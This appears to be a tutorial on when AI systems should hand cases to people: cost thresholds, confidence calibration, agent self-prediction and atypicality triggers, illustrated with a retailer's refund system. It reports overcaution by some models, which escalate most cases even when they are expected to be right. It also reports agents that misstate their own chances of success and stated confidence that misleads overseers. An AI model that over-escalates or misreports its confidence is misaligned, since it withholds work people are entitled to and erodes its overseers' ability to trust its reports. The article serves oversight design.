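# When an AI system should hand a case to a person: triggers based on the input and triggers based on the model's confidence

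## What an escalation policy does and how to score one

Escalation is when an AI system hands a case to a person instead of acting on its own answer. For example, a content-moderation model might pass a borderline post to a moderator, or a software agent might ask before it deletes files. An escalation policy is the rule that decides which cases to hand over, and a trigger is a condition in that rule that sends a case to a person. Researchers also call escalation deferral, rejection or abstention.

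Every automated system has an escalation policy, even if nobody wrote it down. *Act or Escalate* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) points out that an agent that makes a tool call or commits a change has already chosen to act rather than ask. An agent that never asks lets all its errors through, but asking about every case saves nobody any work.

Suppose a retailer's system decides 1,000 refund requests a day and gets 50 of them wrong. The retailer has enough reviewers to examine 100 requests a day, which is its review budget. If the reviewers pick 100 at random, they will see about 5 of the errors, because the system is wrong 5% of the time, and the other 45 will reach customers. A perfect trigger would send the reviewers only the 50 errors, using half the review budget. Real triggers usually fall somewhere in between, but a bad one can catch fewer than 5 errors if it favours cases the model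 handles well.

### Where a trigger gets its signal

The simplest way to find doubtful cases is to ask the language model how likely it is to be right. Its answer is called self-reported confidence. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) built an escalation system for content moderation and collected self-reported confidence both as a number from 0 to 100 and as a band from "very low" to "very high".

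Computed confidence is a score derived from the model's output probabilities rather than from asking the model how confident it is. A model that must choose between "approve" and "refuse" assigns a probability to each, and the larger one, called the maximum softmax probability, is the score. Bachar and colleagues also used the gap between the top two answers and the entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the options. If a vendor hides the probabilities, an operator can run the same request ten times and count how often the answers agree, which measures roughly the same thing but costs ten times as much.

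An input trigger uses properties of the case, such as a refund above $500, a photo that contradicts the courier's record, or a product line that entered the catalogue last week. It doesn't use the answering model's confidence. A designer can combine input triggers with confidence triggers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule under which an agent escalates when the estimated chance of success falls below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. Only the first condition depends on the model's confidence.

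The choice of signal also affects how an engineer builds the system. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), calls a trigger "separated" if it filters cases before they reach the model. Such a filter works with any model, avoids running the model on the cases it removes, and makes the reason for each escalation easy to see. However, it cannot use the model's output to detect likely mistakes. The survey finds that separated filters are mostly used to catch novelty, meaning cases unlike the training data. Ambiguity is harder for a filter to detect. Two refund requests may look identical on the form although only one customer is honest, and a trigger that uses the model's output is more likely to detect that either answer could be right.

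The distinction between confidence triggers and input triggers is blurry, because computed confidence is also a function of the input. The same model given the same request produces the same probabilities. A confidence trigger differs in that its signal passes through the answering model's own assessment of the case, and how much that assessment adds has to be tested empirically.

A model's confidence signal sometimes seems to add little to what the question alone can predict. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state, to predict whether the model's repeated answers to a question would disagree. They compared the probes with a word-frequency classifier that used only the question. In 9 of 11 tests on factual recall, the probe did no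 better than the word-frequency classifier at the layer where the probe first became informative. On multi-step reasoning, the probe did better in 9 of 13 tests. A simulation in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) shows that a score that tracks only how hard the question is, and ignores the answer, can do well on the usual measures of confidence.

Mathematics gives a contrary case. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports how well Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged its chances on mathematical problems before and after solving them. Its confidence had an AUROC of 0.500 beforehand and 0.791 afterwards (AUROC is a ranking measure, explained below, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Here the model's confidence became useful only after it had done the work, so a filter placed before the model could not have used it.

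### The cost threshold

Suppose the retailer has a trustworthy estimate p of the chance that the model's answer is right. A review costs c_l. An error that nobody catches costs c_w, and a correct automatic decision costs nothing. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_w, while escalating costs c_l whatever the answer turns out to be. Escalation is cheaper when

c_l < (1 − p) × c_w, which rearranges to p < 1 − c_l / c_w.

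If a review costs $4 and an error costs $40, the threshold is 1 − 4/40 = 0.90. At p = 0.95, an automatic decision has an expected error cost of $2, which is less than the cost of a review, so the system should act. At p = 0.80, the expected error cost is $8, so the case should go to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that every other threshold has a higher expected cost.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reaches the same rule through exam marking. It proposes telling a model to answer only if its confidence is above t, with one point for a right answer, nothing for "I don't know", and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points. The retailer faces the same 9-to-1 ratio. A correct automatic refund saves it a $4 review, and a wrong one leaves it $36 worse off than a review would have.

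Estimating the two costs is harder than the algebra. Bachar and colleagues multiplied reviewing time by the hourly wage, estimated the cost of an error from the customers it would drive away, and found that a review costs about 0.64 times as much as an error. With that ratio, the formula gives a threshold of only 0.36. They instead chose their threshold by testing values on held-out data, which gave one near 0.5. Part of the gap may come from their cost function, which counts each missed error as a cost and each caught error as a gain, so an error weighs double and the threshold rises.

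The derivation's most important assumption is that p is accurate. If the model overstates its chances of being right by five points, a stated 0.90 should be 0.85, and the retailer takes an expected loss of $6 to save a $4 review. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that the expected cost rises as this bias grows in either direction. (They also found that language models' implicit thresholds differ widely, which the next section covers with the tests of confidence.) The errors also need not be uniform. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that a single threshold is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate one for each class of answer. The retailer would then have one threshold for approvals and another for refusals.

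The formula also assumes that the reviewer is always right and that every error costs $40. If the reviewer misses some errors, each escalation is worth less than the formula predicts. A wrongly approved $2,000 refund costs more than $40. As the cost of an error (c_w) grows, the threshold rises towards 1, where confidence scores are very hard to check.

The formula does not include the review budget. If 300 requests fall below 0.90 on a Monday, 100 reviews will not cover them. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that the best strategy has the same form whether an operator wants to minimise total cost, automate as much as possible under a cap on the error rate, or minimise errors while automating a fixed share of cases. The operator ranks the cases by expected loss and sends those above a cutoff to a person, and only the cutoff depends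 on the goal. The retailer should therefore send its 100 worst-ranked requests, and it can use the 0.90 to judge the size of its review team. If the model has a 0.80 chance of being right on the hundredth request, more reviewers would pay for themselves. If it has a 0.93 chance, the review costs $4 and saves an average of $2.80, so the reviewers could have stopped earlier.

The idea goes back at least to Chow (1957), whose *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* treated reading badly printed characters as a decision problem, to be solved either for preset costs or for a given rejection rate. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) worked out how errors fall as rejections rise. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states Chow's rule in modern notation. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs c, the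 system should accept the top answer only if its probability exceeds 1 − c, which is the same as the retailer's formula. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) treated the subject more systematically under the name selective classification, and Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) applied it to deep learning in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. They preferred to set a target error rate because the cost of a rejection, such as an autopilot disengaging, is hard to specify.

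### Measuring what a trigger catches

Suppose a trigger fills the retailer's 100 review slots with requests that include 30 of the model's 50 errors. The system decides the other 900 of 1,000 requests itself, so its coverage is 90%. The catch rate, the share of errors that reach a person, is 30 out of 50, or 60%. Filling the slots at random would give the same coverage but a catch rate of 10%.

There are two ways to turn the twenty remaining errors into a rate. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, distinguish selective risk, which divides by the cases the system kept (20/900, or 2.2%), from generalized risk, which divides by all cases (20/1,000, or 2.0%). If the 100 cases sent for review were chosen at random, selective risk would stay at the 5% the retailer started with (45/900), while generalized risk would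 fall to 4.5% (45/1,000). Selective risk is the rate that matters to a customer whose request the system decided alone. Traub and colleagues recommend generalized risk for comparing triggers over all possible thresholds, because averaging selective risk gives too much weight to errors made at high confidence.

Scoring a trigger at one budget gives only one point on the curve of remaining errors against the share of cases escalated. The table below lists points along the whole curve for the retailer's example trigger, using invented numbers.

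| Requests escalated | Errors left, random review | Errors left, example trigger | Errors left, perfect trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 50 | 47.5 | 30 | 0 |
| 100 | 45 | 20 | 0 |
| 200 | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| 400 | 30 | 3 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The return on review spending depends on how steep the curve is. The first hundred reviews cost $400 and prevent 30 errors worth $1,200. The second hundred cost $400 and prevent $400 of errors, so the retailer breaks even, as expected when the model is right 90% of the time. The next two hundred cost $800 and prevent $280 of errors.

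In practice, raising the threshold can sharply reduce errors on the kept cases. Geifman and El-Yaniv let an image classifier with an error rate of about 6.5% decline the images on which its top probability was lowest. It kept 79% of the images, and its error rate on those fell to 0.9%. But a higher threshold does not always help. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, shows that accuracy on the kept cases rises steadily with the threshold only if no band of scores is more accurate than everything above it. If refunds scored above 0.99 went wrong more often than those between 0.95 and 0.99, a retailer who raised the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 would send the better decisions to its reviewers and keep the worse ones.

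### Calibration and discrimination

One way to judge a confidence score is by its calibration, meaning how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If the score is well calibrated, about 90% of the refunds decided at 0.90 confidence should be right. The usual summary is expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of cases with similar confidence, weighted by bin size. Suppose a system handles 1,000 requests. It gives 200 of them a confidence of 0.90 and gets 170 right, a gap of five percentage points. It gives the other 800 a confidence of 0.975 and gets 780 right, so there is no gap. Its expected calibration error is 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.01.

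Discrimination is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones. AUROC measures it as the chance that a randomly drawn right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. The retailer's 950 right and 50 wrong decisions form 47,500 such pairs. The example trigger has an AUROC of about 0.88, so it ranks the right answer higher in about 41,800 of them.

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) shows that a model's top probability can rank its answers well and still be a poor estimate of the chance that they are right. The paper's image classifier had an error rate of 5%, much like the refund system, and its wrong answers had an average top probability of 80%. Reading the top probability as the chance of being right would have been badly misleading, but it ranked right answers above wrong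 ones very well, with an AUROC of 0.93.

The opposite failure is easier to miss because the calibration error can be zero. If the refund system is right 95% of the time and attaches a confidence of 0.95 to every request, it is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 and the reviewers who rely on it are back to catching 5 errors a day. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses this construction to argue that calibration should be reported with a ranking measure. If the system instead gives every right decision 0.99 and every wrong one 0.98, the ranking is perfect and the 50 lowest scores are the 50 errors, but a retailer who applies the 0.90 threshold will escalate nothing. Discrimination is therefore necessary under either policy, and a cost threshold requires calibration as well.

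Real models can produce something close to the constant score. Ghosh and colleagues compared confidence signals on 842 questions, of which the models answered 28% correctly. Stated confidence, after they mapped it to probabilities, had a lower calibration error than agreement among sampled answers (0.037 against 0.070) because it stayed near the average success rate. But its resolution, which measures how far a score separates likely successes from likely failures, was about half as high (0.032 against 0.064).

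An average can also hide a group of cases where the model is badly calibrated. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports a model with a calibration error of 0.045 over all its Portuguese test requests and 0.312 on those about dates and times. Small groups inflate the figure somewhat, but hardly sevenfold. The retailer could have the same problem. Its system still states 0.95 for every request, but 200 of the 1,000 requests come from abroad and contain 42 of the 50 errors. The system is perfectly calibrated overall, yet it is right on only 79% of foreign orders, well below the 0.90 threshold, and their confidence score is the same as for all the others. A crude input trigger that sends 100 randomly chosen foreign orders to a person would catch about 21 errors, while using the confidence score to choose 100 requests catches 5.

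AUROC can also mislead because it measures the whole ranking, while people review only the top of it. For example, two scores for the refund system could both have an AUROC of 0.70. The first puts 20 of the 50 errors at the very top of the list and scatters the other 30 at random. The second spreads all 50 evenly through the 620 most doubtful requests. With 100 reviews, the retailer catches about 22 errors using the first score and 8 using the second.

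## Test what the model's confidence is worth

The retailer could ask its model for a confidence score on every refund request and send the 100 lowest-scoring requests to its reviewers. That might catch 30 errors or only 5, depending on how well low scores identify errors. The retailer has to test this on its own past requests, because published results differ by model, task and even prompt wording. The 2026 studies still show how to run such a test and what usually goes wrong.

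### Ways to get a score

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to add a field for it to the model's output. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, made models return each answer with a confidence from 0 to 100 and a list of the files that supported it. Another way is to ask for the confidence in a separate step after the model has answered. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, did this with a number from 0 to 100 and also with a ten-step scale of phrases.

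Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, gave the model its own answer, asked whether it was true, and scored its confidence by comparing the probabilities of the words "True" and "False". This method requires access to the output probabilities, but the score can take any value, whereas a model that writes its confidence as a number tends to reuse a few round ones.

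An operator can also let the model choose between acting and escalating, without asking it for a confidence score. That choice depends on the model's estimate of its chance of being right and on how high the estimate must be before the model acts. A model that never escalates may be overconfident or may have a low threshold, and the two faults need different fixes.

### When the model makes the decision itself

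DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on recorded human decisions, using a smaller and a larger model from each of four families (Qwen3.5, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral). The models had to predict whether a hotel guest would keep a booking, whether a lender would approve an application, whether crowd workers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user would rate higher.

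Each case took two turns. In the first, the model read the case, gave a sentence of reasoning and made a prediction. In the second, it saw that prediction and chose either to implement it or to escalate. Most runs also included a hint about accuracy, taken from a decision tree fitted to the dataset. One hint might be that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The researchers compared cases with different hints to see how accurate a model had to expect to be before it implemented its prediction. They defined the implicit threshold as the expected accuracy at which the model escalated half its cases.

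The implicit thresholds ran from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold over 100% means that the fitted line never fell to one half, so these models would escalate most cases even when the hint gave an accuracy of 100%. The thresholds did not consistently rise or fall with model size. GPT-5-nano's was 91%, 38 points above that of the larger GPT-5-mini, but in the Qwen family the larger model's threshold was 25 points higher. Given the retailer's costs, the threshold should be 90%. GPT-5-nano would be close to that only by chance, and GPT-5-mini would tend to act on refunds it had a 60% chance of getting right.

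The researchers then removed the hint, so a model's escalation rate had to reflect its own estimate of its accuracy. They recovered that estimate by looking up which hint would have produced the same rate. If a model escalates 30% of loan applications without a hint, and also 30% when the hint says 85%, its self-estimate is 85%. The self-estimate was too high in 201 of 304 pairings of a model with a group of cases, or 66%. The overall pattern is more reliable than any single pairing, because the estimates are indirect and depend on removing the hint changing nothing else, and because several models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as the hinted accuracy rose.

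GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average because errors in opposite directions happened to cancel. It estimated its own accuracy at 80%, close to the actual 78%. But its estimate was 38 points too low for one group of loan applications and 27 points too high for one group of Wikipedia comments.

An operator can help correct a model's threshold by telling it how much worse an error is than escalating and letting it reason at length. The researchers treated an error as four times as bad as escalating, which makes 75% the right threshold, and measured how often a model took the action that this rule required. Qwen3.5-9B did so 62.0% of the time at baseline, 63.9% when told the ratio, 61.9% when allowed to reason at length and 78.8% with both. GPT-5-mini went from 64.7% to 75.8% with the ratio, 73.2% with more reasoning and 87.1% with both. The runs with extended reasoning used only 50 cases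 per condition, so small differences among them mean little.

Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples did better still. The examples showed how to read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and escalate if the result exceeded 1. The trained model scored at or near 100% everywhere, including on the film ratings, which were not in its training data.

That result is weaker evidence about the model's confidence than it seems, because the accuracy figure in the hint came from a decision tree that used features of the case, such as the credit score, and no output from the language model. The best policy in the study was therefore an input trigger, with a language model doing the arithmetic. Without the hint, the score fell from 100% to about 84%, because the model made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and then calculated correctly from it. Even 84%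 overstates how good the model's estimates were, since almost any estimate leads to the right action when errors are extremely expensive. At the cost ratio of four, the score was only 48% to 68%.

The score also measures whether the model followed the rule, not whether it caught its errors. When the hint is 91% and the threshold is 75%, a model that follows the rule acts on every case, including the 9% it gets wrong, so it can score perfectly and still catch few of its errors. The retailer could get most of the same benefit by calculating its system's past error rate for each product line and country and writing the rule in ordinary code.

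### Agents that predict their own success

An agent works through many steps, so an operator must also decide when to ask for a confidence estimate. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, compared estimates made before, during and after the work on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software changes that typically span several files. One agent did each task, and another agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the work, the estimating agent could read the task and the code but could not run anything. Afterwards, it could also read the finished patch.

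| Model | Tasks solved | Success predicted after the work | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work | AUROC after a search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% success and achieved 22%. Its average estimate before the work was even higher, at 99%, which is so close to 100% that the estimates are of little use for ranking tasks.

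For all three models, the estimate made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better than the one made after it, even though the later estimate drew on strictly more information. With 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant (for Claude, the 95% intervals are 0.49 to 0.78 before and 0.42 to 0.67 after). Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the agent that reads it. On a task to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the agent first estimated a 45% chance of success and gave the right reason for doubt, which was that it might not know the exact name of the setting. It raised its estimate to 82% after seeing a tidy patch that turned out to fail.

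The result was the opposite in the previous section's mathematical test, where the model's confidence predicted success no better than chance before the work but was useful after it. Perhaps a failed proof leaves a visible gap more often than a failed patch does, but nobody has tested that explanation. An operator should collect both estimates and see which one better ranks its own tasks by likelihood of success.

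Estimates made during the work did not help to warn of failure. Confidence fell over the course of 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's, but it fell about as far in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. The uncertainty of each generated token may be a better signal. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, used labelled runs to learn how this uncertainty relates to final success, without asking the model how confident it was. In a test with a small coding model, the resulting running estimate separated successes from failures better as the answer grew longer. The model handed cases to a larger model, but a person could receive them just as well.

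Kaddour and colleagues also tried telling the agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate. This cut the share of failed tasks with estimates of at least 70% from 72% under the standard prompt to 45%, but it roughly doubled the cost of a check, from $0.23 to $0.52. For GPT, the bug-hunting prompt lowered the estimates for good and bad patches by almost the same amount, so it added no information. Refitting the old scores to the observed success rates gave a much lower calibration error (0.01 against 0.30). For Claude and Gemini, the estimates fell further on bad patches, which would be a real improvement if it holds up in a larger sample.

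### Doubt about the request

A low confidence score can mean that the task is hard or that the request is unclear. If the request is unclear, the person who made it can usually clarify it in a sentence, while a reviewer might have to guess. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, therefore had agents report two numbers at each step, their confidence in the next action and how much the request left open. The second number was on a scale with marks at 0, 0.5 and 1, and an agent that reported 0.5 or above had to ask the user.

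Matsnev tested this on shopping and household tasks after deleting a needed detail, such as a colour or an object, from half of them. Averaged over five models, the separate score improved F1 on the household tasks by 73% compared with a single confidence score. F1 here measures how well a model asks when it needs to and stays silent otherwise. Results for individual models could be much worse. GPT-5.1 asked a question on 48% of the unclear household tasks, and 94% of its questions were justified. On the shopping tasks, it asked on only about a tenth of the unclear requests, and 27% of its questions were justified. Random questions would have been justified about half the time, since about half of the requests were unclear.

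GPT-5.1 was overconfident in its own actions in every test Matsnev ran, with calibration errors from 0.24 to 0.66. The extra questions in the prompt also slightly lowered average task success across all models and benchmarks, from 28.6% with the simplest confidence prompt to 27.0% with the two-number version.

Matsnev compared a confidence score with a score based only on run length, a control worth copying. On the household tasks, a score that combined the confidence from every step predicted success with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96, while 1 divided by the number of steps reached 0.96 to 0.99. Failing runs are longer, and the combined score had mostly measured length, which an operator can get just by counting steps.

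### What stated confidence tracks

A reader takes "90% confident" as a claim about the answer, and Kumaran tested whether a model's confidence can be read that way. A model answered a question and rated its confidence without being told that there would be a second step. It was then shown its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Kumaran could then compare each confidence signal with whether the answer was right and whether the model chose to give it.

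In four models without extended reasoning, computed confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80. Stated confidence scored 0.51 to 0.68 when given as a number and 0.53 to 0.65 when given as a phrase, so at its worst it was barely better than chance. Stated confidence was better at predicting whether the model would stand by its answer than whether the answer was right. The AUROC was 0.16 higher on average across all the combinations tested, including four reasoning models.

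That gap could also appear if stated confidence were an honest but noisy estimate of correctness and the model withheld every answer below some level. Confidence would then predict the withholding perfectly and correctness only roughly. To rule this out, Kumaran removed from stated confidence everything that computed confidence could account for, which should leave only noise if this explanation were right. What remained still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer (a median AUROC of 0.64) but not whether the answer was right (0.49, where 0.5 is chance).

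The argument assumes that computed confidence captures nearly all the evidence about correctness. That is plausible when a model picks an option in one step, but less so when it reasons at length first, because the uncertainty is spread over the whole chain of reasoning and the probability of the final token misses much of it. In the reasoning models, stated confidence ranked answers better than computed confidence in four of the seven cases where both were available, although it still predicted commitment better than correctness in 15 of 16 cases. Unless the operator of a reasoning model runs each request several times, stated confidence may be the best measure available.

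Some designs treat a model's stated confidence and its decision to escalate as two separate safeguards. If both reflect the model's commitment to its answer, they will tend to fail on the same cases. A retailer that pays a refund only when the model gives a high confidence score and decides to act without escalating would then have less protection than it expects.

### The case for using confidence anyway

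Confidence does influence what models do. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* by directly changing the confidence of Gemma 3 27B. They recorded the model's internal activity on questions where its confidence was high and on questions where it was low, then added or subtracted the difference while the model worked on 500 new questions. The model declined 66.5% of the questions at the strongest low-confidence setting and 7.0% at the strongest high-confidence setting.

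A model can follow a consistent escalation policy based on its confidence and still catch errors barely better than chance, as GPT-4o did in another test by Kumaran and colleagues. They gave it 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without and then with the option to decline, and told it that it was better to be safe than sorry. It behaved as if it needed about 77% confidence to answer, and declined 566 questions. Its wrong answers fell from 363 to 134, a drop of 63%. Declining the same number of questions at random would have removed 57% of them.

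Evidence from real use is similarly limited. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers about 500,000 sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code. As tasks became more complex, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. We would hope for this pattern from an agent with some sense of its own uncertainty. But Anthropic cautions that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and that product features such as a planning mode may account for some of the stops.

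The most common reason for stopping, at 35% of stops, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Only 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Many of these stops establish what the user wants, so they would be worthwhile even if the agent never made a mistake. Anthropic makes a similar distinction elsewhere, between gaps an agent can fill through research and questions of preference that only the user can answer. The published figures don't show how many errors the stops prevented, so they can't be used to calculate a catch rate.

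The best evidence that stated confidence carries information comes from recent models. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 76% of the time. If it had stated 0.76 for every answer, it would have scored 0.76 × 0.24, or about 0.18. It scored 0.103, so its confidence must have separated many of the right answers from the wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with 55% accuracy, would have scored about 0.25 by stating 0.55 for every answer, but it scored 0.367. A retailer using that model would do better to ignore its stated probabilities than to trust them.

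Newer models are often better calibrated, but not always. The calibration error on *ConfidenceBench* fell from 0.141 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.069 for Opus 4.6, and from 0.198 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.086 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Flash-Lite, from the same generation as Gemini 3.1 Pro, had the highest error, at 0.344, and a human tester had the lowest.

*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that when newer flagship models judge whether a text is faithful to its source, their verdicts agree with their stated confidence more closely than older models' verdicts did. A model can still be consistent with itself and wrong, which is the pattern Kumaran describes.

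Recent models can also rank very hard tasks in advance by how likely they are to succeed. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. It then stated a probability for each and attempted the 87 that survived an audit. The probabilities had an AUROC of 0.714. The model had already excluded conjectures it thought it was unlikely to settle, so the rest were probably harder to tell apart than an ordinary mix.

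Good calibration on an easy test is weak evidence of good calibration on a hard one. On Sánchez's chart-reading quiz, GPT-5.6-sol's average stated confidence of 97.9 nearly matched its accuracy of 97.1%. Fable 5 was equally accurate but stated an average confidence of 89.3, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 97.8 and was right 84.3% of the time. Sánchez then gave the models financial questions whose answers were scattered through a folder of irrelevant documents. The three models' accuracy fell to between 67.5% and 78.9%, and Sánchez reports that models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. This test had only 41 questions, each run three times, but it resembles office work more closely than a quiz does.

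### Turning a score into a probability

Labelled cases can correct a confidence score that ranks cases well but overstates how likely the model is to be right. Terven and colleagues let Qwen3-14B answer trivia questions only when its true-or-false score exceeded a threshold of 65% or 85%. With the raw score, the model answered 71.0% of the questions and got 35.7% of those wrong. The researchers then used 500 labelled answers to fit a curve that maps the score to observed accuracy. With the corrected score, the model answered 20.2% of the questions and got 23.0% of those wrong.

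The correction left the AUROC at 0.779 because it rescaled the confidence scores without changing their order. Training a separate copy of the model on 8,000 labelled answers to judge whether an answer was right improved the order and raised the AUROC to 0.852. The system then answered 30.9% of the questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong.

Neither repair carried over to new material. Terven and colleagues applied the same corrected scores to a second set of factual questions without refitting them. At the 65% threshold, the simple correction let through 106 of 500 answers. At least 65% of those should have been right, but about 63% were wrong. The trained judge did better, with 46% wrong, but under the study's scoring rule both would have scored worse than a system that declined every question. A retailer that calibrates its score on clothing refunds should expect to recalibrate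 it when it starts selling electronics.

Testing the model's confidence is likely to help a system that follows a cost threshold more than a cleverer rule would. Shaikh proves, for a simplified model of an agent at work, that an escalation policy's extra cost is limited by how far its probabilities are from the truth. The damage comes mainly from confidently wrong answers.

### Checks to run before the score controls anything

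The retailer should start with a random sample of past decisions and have people establish the right answer for each. The sample must include requests that nobody escalated, because the missed errors are among them. With a 5% error rate, 1,000 requests will contain about 50 errors, enough to measure an AUROC of 0.70 to within about 0.08. At $4 a review, the sample costs $4,000 and uses ten days of the review budget. A sample of 200 would contain only about 10 errors, too few to distinguish a decent AUROC from a poor one.

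It helps to check how the scores are distributed before calculating anything. In one of Kumaran's tests, Gemma 4 31B stated a confidence of 100 on more than 98% of the questions. Suppose the refund system gives 980 of the 1,000 requests a score of 100 and the other 20 a score of 95, and that those 20 include 8 errors. The score then singles out only 20 requests for the 100 review slots. The other 80 slots have to be filled at random and will catch about 3 more errors, for a total of about 11. Asking the model for a phrase instead of a number, or reading the probabilities it assigns to "True" and "False", may spread the scores out.

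The retailer next measures the catch rate at its real review budget by counting the errors among the 100 cases in the sample with the lowest confidence. Random selection would catch 5, but beating that is too easy. A fairer comparison is a crude rule that doesn't use the model's confidence, such as sending a person the largest refunds or, for an agent, the longest runs. If the confidence score catches no more errors than the crude rule, it isn't worth using.

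The retailer should then compare stated confidence with accuracy separately for each product line, country and type of request. If the model is overconfident in every group, one correction will fix it. If it is overconfident in some groups and underconfident in others, as GPT-5-mini was on loans and Wikipedia comments, any single correction that helps one group will make another worse. Each group then needs its own correction, and small groups may not contain enough errors to fit one.

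If the model chooses whether to escalate, the retailer also needs to know its implicit threshold. It can measure this as DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju did, by putting a stated accuracy in the prompt, varying it, and noting where the model starts to act on more than half the requests. The retailer should also test the prompt's wording. Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma 3 27B to decline whenever its confidence fell below a given level, using a prompt that had worked on other models, and it declined fewer than 5% of the questions until that level reached 80%. They then tried 20 paraphrases, and 13 made the model decline more than 80% of the time when the level was set at 100%. The retailer should repeat these tests whenever it changes the prompt or the vendor replaces the model, since even two models from one family can have thresholds 38 points apart.

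Finally, someone should read the errors the model made with the highest confidence. If 20 of the 50 wrong refunds have scores above 0.99, and so do most of the correct ones, no confidence threshold will catch those 20 without sending reviewers nearly every case. Catching them requires a trigger based on the request itself.

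## Flag inputs unlike the training data

Suppose the retailer's model was trained on clothing refunds, and the shop starts selling refurbished laptops. The model might approve the first laptop request with 0.99 confidence because the customer's message reads like a complaint about a shirt, so a confidence trigger would let it through. An atypicality trigger instead measures how well the training data covers each request and escalates those with the worst coverage.

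### How to measure atypicality

Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, define the atypicality of an input x as

a(x) = −max_y log P(x | y).

Here y is a class, such as "approve" or "refuse", and P(x | y) is the class-conditional density, which is high if many training cases from that class resemble x. The formula takes the highest density because a request only has to be ordinary for one class. Densities over hundreds of features are tiny, so the logarithm makes them easier to work with, and the minus sign gives rare inputs high scores. An input can be atypical without being new. For example, the retailer may have sold left-handed golf gloves for years and still have only three refund requests for them in its training data.

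The true density is unknown, so an engineer has to estimate it. For a neural network that sorts inputs into classes, the main method in the study runs the training cases through the network and records their features, which are the numbers in the last layer before the output. It averages the features of each class to find the class's centre. It then computes a covariance matrix, which describes how widely cases spread around their centres in each direction, and treats the spread as Gaussian to convert distances from the centres into densities. All classes share one matrix, because estimating a separate one for each takes far more data. With 500 features, even a single matrix has 125,250 distinct entries.

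Suppose the refund model has only two features and was trained on equal numbers of approvals and refusals. Approvals centre on (0, 0) and refusals on (4, 0). In both classes the first feature has a standard deviation of 1, the second has a standard deviation of 2, and the two are uncorrelated. To find how far a new request is from a centre, the engineer squares the difference in each feature, divides it by that feature's variance, and adds the results. The square root of this sum is the Mahalanobis distance.

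| | Request A, at (1, 2) | Request B, at (1, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance to approvals | 1/1 + 4/4 = 2 | 1/1 + 36/4 = 10 |
| Squared distance to refusals | 9/1 + 4/4 = 10 | 9/1 + 36/4 = 18 |
| Atypicality | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| Confidence in "approve" | 0.98 | 0.98 |

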